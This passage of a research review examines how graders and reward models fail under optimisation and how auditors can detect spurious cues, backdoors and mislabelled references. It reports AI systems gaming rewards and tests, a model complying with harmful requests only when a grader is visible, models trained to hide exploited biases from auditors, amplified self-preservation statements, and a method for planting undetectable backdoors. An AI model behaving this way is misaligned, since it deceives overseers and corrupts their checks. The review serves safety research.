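With λ = 8, the length penalty deducted 0.8 points for an extra ten tokens. Over four runs per setting, as λ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already tend to penalise doubt.

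An overseer who tested the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers could not have predicted this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes useful information, even if the overseer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The reason is that the outcome also depends on the model being trained. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy satisfies

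new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the repaired reward still gives overconfident answers 1 point more than other answers, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of an overconfident answer by e⁵, or about 148. A starting model that gives such answers once in 10,000 tries will end up giving them 1.5% of the time, which hardly matters. One that gives them once in 100 tries will end up at 60%. The grader and its score on the fixed test set are the same in both cases.

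A positive counterpart to the proof shows that the overseer can tell the outcomes apart by also examining the outputs of models trained before and after the repair, and measuring both their true quality and the average amount of every spurious feature. This supports the case for fresh labels, since the overseer needs some way to measure true quality. Fresh labels show whether quality rose or fell, but when the cues are unknown, the overseer can rule out a move only to those cues that somebody thought to measure.

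Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published repairs had all of this evidence. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when the team retested them. Twelve others had evidence of improved quality in trained or selected outputs, but no report of what had happened to other cues. Studies of the rest did not measure the change in quality in such outputs. When the team retested one repair, the removal of linear directions from a reward model, it still helped four of five reward models when they selected among many answers. Another repair reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a set of prompts. But within individual prompts, where selection takes place, three of the four recent reward models ended up with a stronger correlation than before, in favour of short answers. The evidence therefore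 shows that the usual tests would not reveal a failed repair, not that most repairs fail.

Training a more robust reward model from the start has a similarly mixed record. *RRM* (2024) added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data, and an ordinary reward model learned to favour the phrase. The paper's method adds extra training examples to help separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. A reward model trained this way was less affected by the phrase when it selected the best of several answers.

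In that test, the phrase was unrelated to the quality of the answers being selected. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied the harder case in which the two are related. They trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but here the better answers were the ones that mentioned "AI", and it chose those. In 41% of the resulting preference pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", compared with 0.1% in which only the rejected one did. A survey of human labellers found a similar imbalance.

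After reinforcement learning on these preferences, the share of answers containing the keyword "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%. The share also rose when Hahm and colleagues instead used four outside reward models to pick the best of several answers, even though all four scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was similar. The same method amplified sexist claims, promotion of particular brands, and statements favouring the model's own preservation.

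They then tested whether fresh labels would help. In each of five rounds, they sampled answers from the best model so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the results to the preference data, and retrained both the reward model and the language model. The bias grew almost as quickly in rounds two and three as in round one. Its growth slowed in round four, and the bias was largely under control in round five, but by then answer quality was also improving more slowly.

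The delay occurred because nearly every answer contained the keyword after the first round, so the new pairs mostly compared one biased answer with another. A reward model can't learn anything about the keyword from such pairs, and they reduced the bias only by diluting the earlier data. Robust reward models, including RRM, had the same trade-off between bias and win rate. RRM kept the keyword to at most 67% of answers, but the win rate against the original model was only 70%, compared with above 90% for a method that let the keyword reach 100% of answers.

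Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked bias to quality, and they say nobody knows whether such a link arises in normal training. When they made biased and unbiased answers equally good, the bias did not grow. The answers with "AI" really were better and the reward models correctly scored them higher, so the result is not quite a failure of accuracy. It does show that fresh labels have two separate uses. An overseer can use them to measure how good the current outputs are, which works for any random sample, or to retrain the grader, which works only if the sample contains answers both with and without the cue.

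### Models that behave differently when graded

Fresh labels also have to come from the situation the overseer cares about, which is harder to arrange if a model behaves differently when it expects a grade. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most badly flawed automatically graded tasks they could find. The resulting model often cheated on graded tasks. It refused ordinary harmful requests, such as requests for help with a terrorist plot, just as the regular model did. But the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

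If that account is right, a labelled sample of the model's ordinary conversations would make it look safe, and a sample of its graded work would make it look much worse than users would find it, though each sample would be accurate for its own setting. An overseer could treat a visible grader like any other suspected cue, label outputs produced with and without it, and report the two error rates separately.

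How often a grader encounters cheating also depends on the model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays figures from the testing company Gray Swan, first reported by TechCrunch, on how often models exploited a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. These scenarios may well have made cheating unusually easy, so the rates don't show how often the models cheat on ordinary benchmarks. But a scoring program checked only on GPT-6.2 Astra's outputs could be badly wrong about the other two models.

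### An experiment that would settle it

The studies above give good reason to doubt that accuracy on old outputs carries over to optimised ones. They provide much less evidence on how well human relabelling would work during training, because Liu et al. and Hahm et al. used language models in place of experts at that stage, and Lamparth et al. used tests with an answer key.

A direct test would begin with, say, five graders that have similar accuracy on the same human-labelled answers, two of them with a rare planted cue that the people running the test don't know about. Each grader would be used to train two starting models under three conditions. In the first, the grader would never change. In the second, experts would label a random sample of current outputs at regular intervals, and the developers would retrain the grader on those labels. In the third, the developers would retrain the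 grader on the same number of extra labels, but all for outputs from before training. The third condition is needed to tell whether any improvement in the second comes from having fresher labels or just more of them.

At five stages of every run, separate experts would label 200 random outputs without knowing which condition or stage they came from. This is enough to estimate the share of good answers to within about 7 percentage points. The developers would never see these labels. The study would need 30,000 labels in total, between four and five times as many as people provided for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Collecting them would be expensive, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

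If quality kept rising in the second condition after it had begun to fall in the other two, that would show that fresh labels can keep up with optimisation, as the defenders of labelled samples claim. If quality fell between one relabelling and the next, the critics would be right about that interval, and the developers could repeat the test with shorter intervals until labelling cost more than the grader was worth. Fresh labels might also measure the damage accurately at every stage but fail to undo it, as in the results of Hahm and colleagues. In that case, an overseer should use the labels to decide when to stop training, and should not expect a retrained grader to make it safe to continue.

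## What does an audit that finds nothing show?

When an audit finds no spurious cue, the grader may be sound or the auditor's methods may have missed a cue, and the audit report looks the same either way.

Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a grader has a serious spurious cue. If the audit finds 80% of such cues and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 17%, since 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17. If the audit finds only 20% of them, the chance falls only to 44%. A clean result therefore means little unless someone has measured how often the audit finds cues that are there. The overseer also needs to know how rare a cue the audit could have missed, because optimisation can make a rare cue common.

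### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Researchers can plant cues and measure how often an audit finds them, as Wang and colleagues did for one step of their automated search. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested tools that explain the decisions of image classifiers. The classifiers estimated bone age from X-rays of children's hands, assessed arthritis in knee X-rays, or named dog breeds.

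The researchers planted each cue by altering the training images of a single class. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. The other two cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

They then checked whether the classifier had learned the cue. They added the cue to images that the classifier had put in other classes, and measured how often the classifier switched to the class with the planted cue. This "spurious score" is a flip rate on counterfactual pairs. A classifier counted as spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three cues.

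Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of tool. Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that most affected a decision. Concept activation measures how much a decision depends on a concept the user defines with examples. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a decision.

The table gives results for four heatmap methods and the hospital tag. Each figure measures how similar two heatmaps are, with 1 meaning identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

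| Heatmaps compared | A high value means | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious classifier and an ideal heatmap of the tag, on images with the tag | The tool finds a known cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Spurious and normal classifiers, on images without the tag | The tool gives no warning of an unknown cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal classifiers, on images with the tag | The tool raises false alarms | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |

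The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they also did this for normal classifiers, which did not use it. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that a classifier relied on it. When the user named the cue, concept activation detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When nobody named the cue, the other concepts looked much the same for spurious and normal classifiers.

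Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools reliably reveals an unknown cue. Their heatmap results support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. On images without the tag, the spurious classifiers' heatmaps did look different from those of clean classifiers. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is roughly "weak" by the researchers' own standard. But a user would not normally have a clean classifier for comparison, and an unusual heatmap can't point to a tag that isn't in the image.

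The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Spurious classifier, not told | Spurious classifier, told | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told |
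|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Participants who knew nothing about the cues did not clearly reject the spurious classifier, whichever tool they used. Among those who knew about the cues, only the users of concept activation rejected it. The explanations did lower the uninformed participants' median rating of it from 4 to 3, but a middling rating might not stop anyone from using the classifier.

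### Information that people could not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these measures were faulty. In a simple test with artificial explanations, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, while a perfect heatmap scored 1.000. The measure barely separated a perfect tool from a useless one, so it gives little information about the tools in between.

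Cardozo and colleagues' alternative replaces the human user with a program. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious classifiers and 100 normal ones. They then trained the program to tell the two groups apart using the explanations of 70 classifiers from each group, and tested it on the remaining 30 from each. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and means the explanations gave the program no useful information.

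On simple drawings of shapes, heatmaps scored between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the cue, and lists of influential training images scored between 0.80 and 0.89. Heatmaps were informative even when the cue was absent, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on images that lacked the cue but came from the class in which it was planted. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about unknown cues, in a form people can't see.

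Their result fits the weak similarities in the earlier study, but it doesn't give an overseer a way to find an unknown cue. The program learned from 140 classifiers, and the researchers had planted the cue in half of them. An overseer with one suspect grader has no such examples to train a program on.

Both studies used images, and neither tested the automated searches or counterfactual pairs that auditors now use on language graders. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment on text classifiers, in which how well heatmaps worked depended on the task and the cue. The difference between confirming a suspected cue and discovering an unsuspected one probably carries over to text. Even if a sample of answers happened to include the flawed grader's cue phrase, an auditor who highlighted the most influential words would have to notice the phrase among the other highlighted words. A cue such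 as tone might be as hard to see as the blur, because no single word carries it.

### An auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested auditors on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had trained to exploit biases in reward models. The auditors therefore examined a chatbot, not a grader.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these biases, and it also began to exploit the other five. Finally, they trained it to conceal this behavior when questioned.

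Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. To succeed, a team had to trace an odd behaviour to the reward-model biases and list more than 90% of them. The table shows how much work each team did before discovering that the model had learned about the biases. In a prefilled reply, the auditor writes the opening words and the model continues from there.

| Team | Access | Tools that led to the answer | Researcher-hours | Succeeded |
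|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder, prefilled replies | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled replies, keyword search | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | The model's replies only | None | More than 70 | No |

Access to the training data seems to have mattered most. Team 3 succeeded without using the weights, by combining the model's replies with a search of the data. Team 4 had no access to the data and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining text they received.

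The evidence for sparse autoencoders is weaker than Team 1's time of 1.5 hours suggests. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with access to sparse autoencoders and split it only after one auditor had found the answer, so 1.5 hours is the fastest individual's time. That auditor, the only active member of Team 1, looked for features that responded to a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary semantic search for the same sentence ranked one of the invented documents 20th. The autoencoder did better on some other inputs, such as examples of the odd behaviour itself, where semantic search failed.

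The game was easier than a grader audit in one important way, because the training data included documents that described the flaw. Preference data normally don't include such documents. But the model had also been trained to conceal its flaw, which made the game harder, since developers don't normally train graders to do that. The game included one flawed model and no clean one, so its results can't be used to estimate a general detection rate or a false alarm rate.

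Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it. After they trained it to resist interrogation, an automated red team got almost no confessions, even when it was given the biases and could prefill the model's replies. Marks and colleagues had got relevant information from 11.4% of samples by having the original model continue a description of the assistant's behaviour. This method also stopped working in the replication.

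These simple methods failed to get the model to explain its behavior, but it exploited the biases as often as before. An auditor who compared recipes could still have counted the ones with unnecessary chocolate. The researchers also found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases, although the autoencoder had not been trained on the invented documents. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and without another auditing game the researchers couldn't tell whether it would have helped someone who didn't already know the answer.

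The way researchers plant a flaw can also determine whether auditors find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and used an AI agent as the auditor. The agent did better on models trained on documents about a behaviour than on models trained on examples of it, and training the models more strongly not to confess made the task harder still. Graders learn their cues from labelled examples, so the lower success rates on models trained on examples may be more relevant to them. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under audit, which gives some support to broad behavioural testing.

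### Measuring the detection rate of a grader audit

A direct test would use graders with different planted cues. Researchers could train 30 flawed graders and 10 clean ones, without telling the auditors how many were clean. The cues would range from fixed phrases to tone. Some would appear in a fifth of all answers and others in one in 1,000. The researchers would plant the cues by skewing the preference labels, since real graders can acquire cues that way, and would confirm each cue with counterfactual pairs.

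If auditors with a fixed budget found 24 of the 30 cues, their detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 92%. Their results on the clean graders would show how often they raised false alarms. An overseer should look at the results for each kind of cue separately, because a high average detection rate could hide a complete failure on rare kinds.

Planted cues may still be easier or harder to find than natural ones. To check this, two teams could audit the same real grader independently. Suppose the first team found ten cues and the second found eight, with four on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's cues. If it was equally likely to find any cue, its eight would be about 40% of the total, so the grader would have about 20 cues, six of them still unknown. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. Teams with similar tools tend to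 find the same easy cues, which makes the estimate too low, so an overseer should treat it as a rough minimum.

### The rule of three

Random sampling puts a limit on how common an unseen failure can be. Suppose an overseer checks n random outputs for one serious kind of failure, such as a high score for dangerous advice, and finds none. If the true failure rate is p and the outputs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

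(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

When a random sample contains no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the sample size. For 3,000 outputs, the limit is about 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a sample of that size would contain no failures at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%.

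This result is compatible with a trigger that appears in one of every 2,000 outputs, since a sample of 3,000 would contain no examples of it about 22% of the time. Suppose the grader gives its top score only to answers with the trigger. A developer who generated 10,000 answers and kept the one with the highest score would then have a 99.3% chance of selecting an answer with the trigger (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Even with 64 answers, the chance would be about 3%, more than 60 times the trigger's original rate.

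| Random outputs checked, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 new outputs, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 100% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10% |

Suppose an overseer wants to use 10,000 future outputs and wants 95% confidence that the chance of any failure among them is at most 5%. The overseer would have to check about 600,000 outputs, 60 times as many as they want to use, and find no failures. Each check would also have to be reliable. The calculation assumes that future outputs come from the same source as the checked ones, which is no longer true once a model trains on the grader's scores.

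### Estimating rates too low to sample

Some researchers try to estimate how likely rare failures are without waiting for them to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two approaches to estimating how often random inputs would make a small language model choose a particular next token. The models had one, two or four layers. The researchers measured the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

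Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the rare event more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a trigger appears in one of 2,000 ordinary answers, and an overseer samples from a source where half the answers contain it. Each answer with the trigger then counts as (1/2,000) / (1/2) = 1/1,000 of a failure. About 500 of 1,000 samples would contain the trigger, giving an estimated failure rate of 500 × (1/1,000) / 1,000, or one in 2,000. But the overseer first needs a search that can find triggering inputs, so importance sampling misses the same failures that an attack would miss.

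Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach values that cause the rare output, so it doesn't need to find a triggering input. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

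Importance sampling did better overall, and the main version of activation extrapolation also beat ordinary sampling. However, before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates using known true rates, which an overseer would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoided this adjustment. They found that importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest outputs, while Wu and Hilton's activation method tended to overestimate. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a chance of one in a million could be six steps, each with a chance of one in ten. This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted as equally bad, but the activation method could do better when underestimates counted as much worse. A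 safety auditor might therefore prefer the activation method, despite its lower accuracy, because it tends to overestimate the risk.

These experiments covered only single-token outputs of very small models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested full-sized chatbots, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured the probability that the model would produce a harmful output for each query, including queries it usually refused. The highest probability in a set of queries rose predictably with the size of the set, so they could fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to larger sets.

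In Jones and colleagues' formula, −ln(p) falls as a power of the number of queries, where p is the riskiest query's chance of producing the harmful output. If −ln(p) were 16 for 100 queries and 8 for 1,000, it would halve with each tenfold increase, reaching 4 for 10,000 queries and 2 for 100,000. Between 100 and 100,000 queries, p would rise from about one in nine million to 14%. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

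An overseer could apply this to a judge by having it grade each deliberately bad answer many times and recording how often each answer passed. This should work best for failures that become gradually more likely from one answer to the next. The flawed grader's cue phrase acts more like a switch, so scores on answers without it give no warning. The forecasts also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution.

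None of these studies estimated how often a grader's rare failures occur, but a large test of the estimation methods would be feasible. Researchers could plant triggers for high scores in a small reward model at known rates, from one in 10,000 answers to one in ten million. They could then generate 100 million solutions to maths problems, all altered to be wrong, and have the reward model score them. Every high score would be an error, so no expert labels would be needed. The estimation methods would be given only 100,000 of these solutions. If their estimates were usually within a factor of ten of the true error rates, overseers would have a reason to trust the methods on triggers too rare to sample. If the methods missed the switch-like triggers, overseers could only make claims about error rates high enough to measure by sampling.

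### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A trigger may also be hidden on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor, a secret way to change the verdict on any application with a tiny edit, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. A company that supplied a grader could use a similar backdoor to sell high scores.

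Goldwasser and colleagues' most general construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The company modifies the classifier to check whether an inconspicuous part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the verdict the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone without the key, who can only submit inputs and see verdicts, has no feasible way to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and that nobody can forge the signatures.

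This version offers no guarantee against a tester who examines the classifier's internals. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of model: those based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. In both, the company tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even a tester with the weights and all the training data can't feasibly tell whether there is a backdoor, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. The paper does not prove this for the much deeper networks used as language graders.

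The theorem concerns backdoors that are planted deliberately, so it doesn't show that accidental cues are undetectable. Ordinary training has no secret key and no reason to produce a signature check. A model being trained against the grader also has no better chance than a tester of finding an input that triggers such a backdoor, so the danger comes from people who have the key. But the theorem does mean that an audit based only on inputs and verdicts can't guarantee, in general, that a grader from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor.

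An overseer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. However, Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the overseer knows roughly how large a change to the input triggers the backdoor.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) describes a way to avoid giving the suspicious input to the model at all. For a linear function f with f(0) = 0, the value at an input x can be calculated from a random input r:

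f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The model evaluates only x + r and r. If r is uniformly random, each of these looks like a random input, so a trigger in x has no effect. If the model is wrong on a share ε of random inputs, the calculated answer is wrong with probability at most 2ε, whatever x contains. The paper proves versions of this for data that closely follow a linear or polynomial function, and gives a way to repair a whole model for another restricted class of functions. It presents these results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

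This method doesn't transfer directly to language graders, because adding random text to an essay and then subtracting that text's score wouldn't recover the essay's own score. Paraphrasing every answer before scoring it is a rough equivalent. It would often remove the phrase that affects the flawed grader's scores, even if nobody knew about that phrase, but no theorem guarantees this. The paraphrasing model could also remove real differences in quality or add new cues.

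To guard against a deliberate backdoor, the overseer needs evidence about how the supplier trained the grader. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure correctly, using random numbers the supplier could not choose. These proofs would require considerably more computation than the training. They also work only when the supplier provides computing power for a standard procedure, not when the overseer relies on the supplier's expertise to design the training. An overseer who can't get such a proof would have to train the grader independently.

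## Can the reference labels be trusted?

Every check so far compares the grader with something the overseer treats as correct, such as expert labels, an answer key or a test script. These references can fail in three ways. Experts may disagree because a question has no single right answer, people may respond to the same cues as the grader, and some work is too hard for the available people to judge.

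The damage from labellers' mistakes depends on whether they coincide with the grader's. The invented grader with the rare flaw is right on 89.2% of its 1,000 labelled answers, and a grader without the flaw would be right on 90%. If the labellers got a random 5% of answers wrong, the two graders would appear to be right on about 85.3% and 86%. Both would look less accurate than they are, but the grader without the flaw would still score slightly higher.

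Suppose instead that the labellers' only weakness is the cue phrase, so they also pass all ten bad answers that contain it. The flawed grader now agrees with the labels on 90.2% of answers and the grader without the flaw agrees on 89.2%, so the overseer would choose the wrong one. If the phrase later spread to 40% of answers, new labels would not help, because the labellers would pass 70% of the answers, as the flawed grader would, although only half are good.

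### Questions with more than one right answer

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied rating tasks on which more than one answer can be correct, a situation they call indeterminacy. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, can depend on its cultural context. Most rating forms still make people pick one option, which is a forced choice. A form could instead let them mark every option they consider reasonable, and the marked options are then their response set. The two are related by

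O = F(Eθ)

Here θ lists the share of people who hold each response set, E gives the chance that someone carelessly reports a different set, and F gives the chance that a person picks each option from their set. O is the resulting share of forced choices for each option.

Suppose 20% of people consider only "toxic" reasonable for some comment, 40% consider only "acceptable" reasonable, and 40% would accept either. If nobody is careless and everyone in the last group picks "acceptable", O is 20% toxic and 80% acceptable. Suppose also that the overseer's policy is to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. This comment should be removed, because 60% could reasonably call it toxic. A judge that removes it applies the policy correctly but disagrees with the majority label, so a standard comparison counts the removal as an error and favours a judge that leaves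 the comment up.

No analysis of the forced choices can fix this, because they would look the same if 80% of people considered only "acceptable" reasonable, in which case the comment should stay. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no careless mistakes, an overseer can recover the response sets only if the form has an option for every possible set. Adding a third option, "either is reasonable", would be enough here.

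In their simulations, forced choices caused the most trouble when people and models resolved their doubts in opposite directions, as when people leaned towards "acceptable" and a judge leaned towards "toxic". Careless human ratings usually mattered less, even when 30% of ratings were careless, because they affect the comparison with every judge in much the same way. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. One rating per item on a form with every option did as well as three on a form that left some out.

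The evidence from real ratings is less direct. Guerdan and colleagues compared five judges on a public set of online comments whose raters had made forced choices. The raters had not given response sets, so the researchers tried several assumptions about how many of those who had not chosen "toxic" would have accepted it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the majority labels. If none would have accepted "toxic", it was also the best judge for filtering and made the same decision as people on 61% of comments. If 40% would have, it matched people on only 42% of comments, while Mistral Small matched them on every comment.

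That doesn't make Mistral Small a good judge. It matched people on only 6% of comments under the first assumption, so it probably flagged nearly everything, and the second assumption probably made nearly every comment count as toxic. But the ranking of the judges depended on a number nobody had measured. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the judge chosen by its agreement with forced choices performed 31% worse than the judge chosen with response sets.

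Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference has the same problem, because it corrects the grader's average towards the average of the labels.

### Answers that persuade people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training can mislead human labellers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training against a reward model.) People checked answers a model gave before and after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers already knew whether each answer was correct.

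On one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. People had three minutes with the passage to decide whether the answer was right. Several readers without a time limit had established the correct answers. On the other task, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to test it. Tests, 34 per problem on average, determined whether the program was correct.

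| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model fitted to this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

After training, the share of correct answers had barely changed, but the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human checkers wrote.

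In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage task were never given the passage. The model being trained was given only the beginning, at most 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

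Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original study's first author told them that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

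Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such misleading answers. It doesn't affect the finding that people who had the passage in front of them approved about two-thirds of the misleading answers, which should worry an overseer who relies on human labels. People also approved more than 40% of the untrained model's wrong answers, so three minutes was too short to label answers about passages of this length reliably, with or without the training.

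### Replacing the labellers with language models

Developers might use a language model to check reference labels because it reads quickly. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on grammar benchmarks. Each item is a pair of sentences, one of which the benchmark's creators labelled acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. On 19 pairs, at most half of the judges had chosen the sentence labelled acceptable, so a useful validator should find those pairs.

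Tang and Qu compared Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna with panels drawn from the human judges. They scored the models and the panels against the judges who were not on the panel.

| Validator | Agreement with the human majority | Rejected labels found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Each model, choosing between the sentences | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
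| Majority of the three models, choosing | 94.9% | 11% | 29% |
| Each model, rating sentences separately | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 9–19% |

All three models agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did, but they found less than half as many of the rejected labels as the panel. A program that accepted every label would agree with people on about 95% of pairs but find none of the 19 rejected ones.

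With only 19 such pairs, the estimates are rough. Tang and Qu had registered a test of whether the best model was worse than three people, and the difference could have been due to chance. Of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, 112 had rejected labels. The models that chose between sentences found 38% to 46% of those labels, and people found about 50%. A rejected label isn't necessarily wrong, since speakers of different dialects may disagree.

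The models' false alarms are better evidence against using them alone. Tang and Qu scored ten open language models on the English and French pairs. The models did 18.9 percentage points worse on the pairs that people accepted but Gemini flagged than on those that both accepted. Deleting every pair Gemini flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs had no effect. The gap was 13.4 points in Dutch. The validator and the models under test apparently make mistakes on the same unusual but acceptable sentences, so deleting those sentences makes the benchmark easier for the models it should test. Tang and Qu recommend sending the flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them.

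### Test scripts that reject correct code

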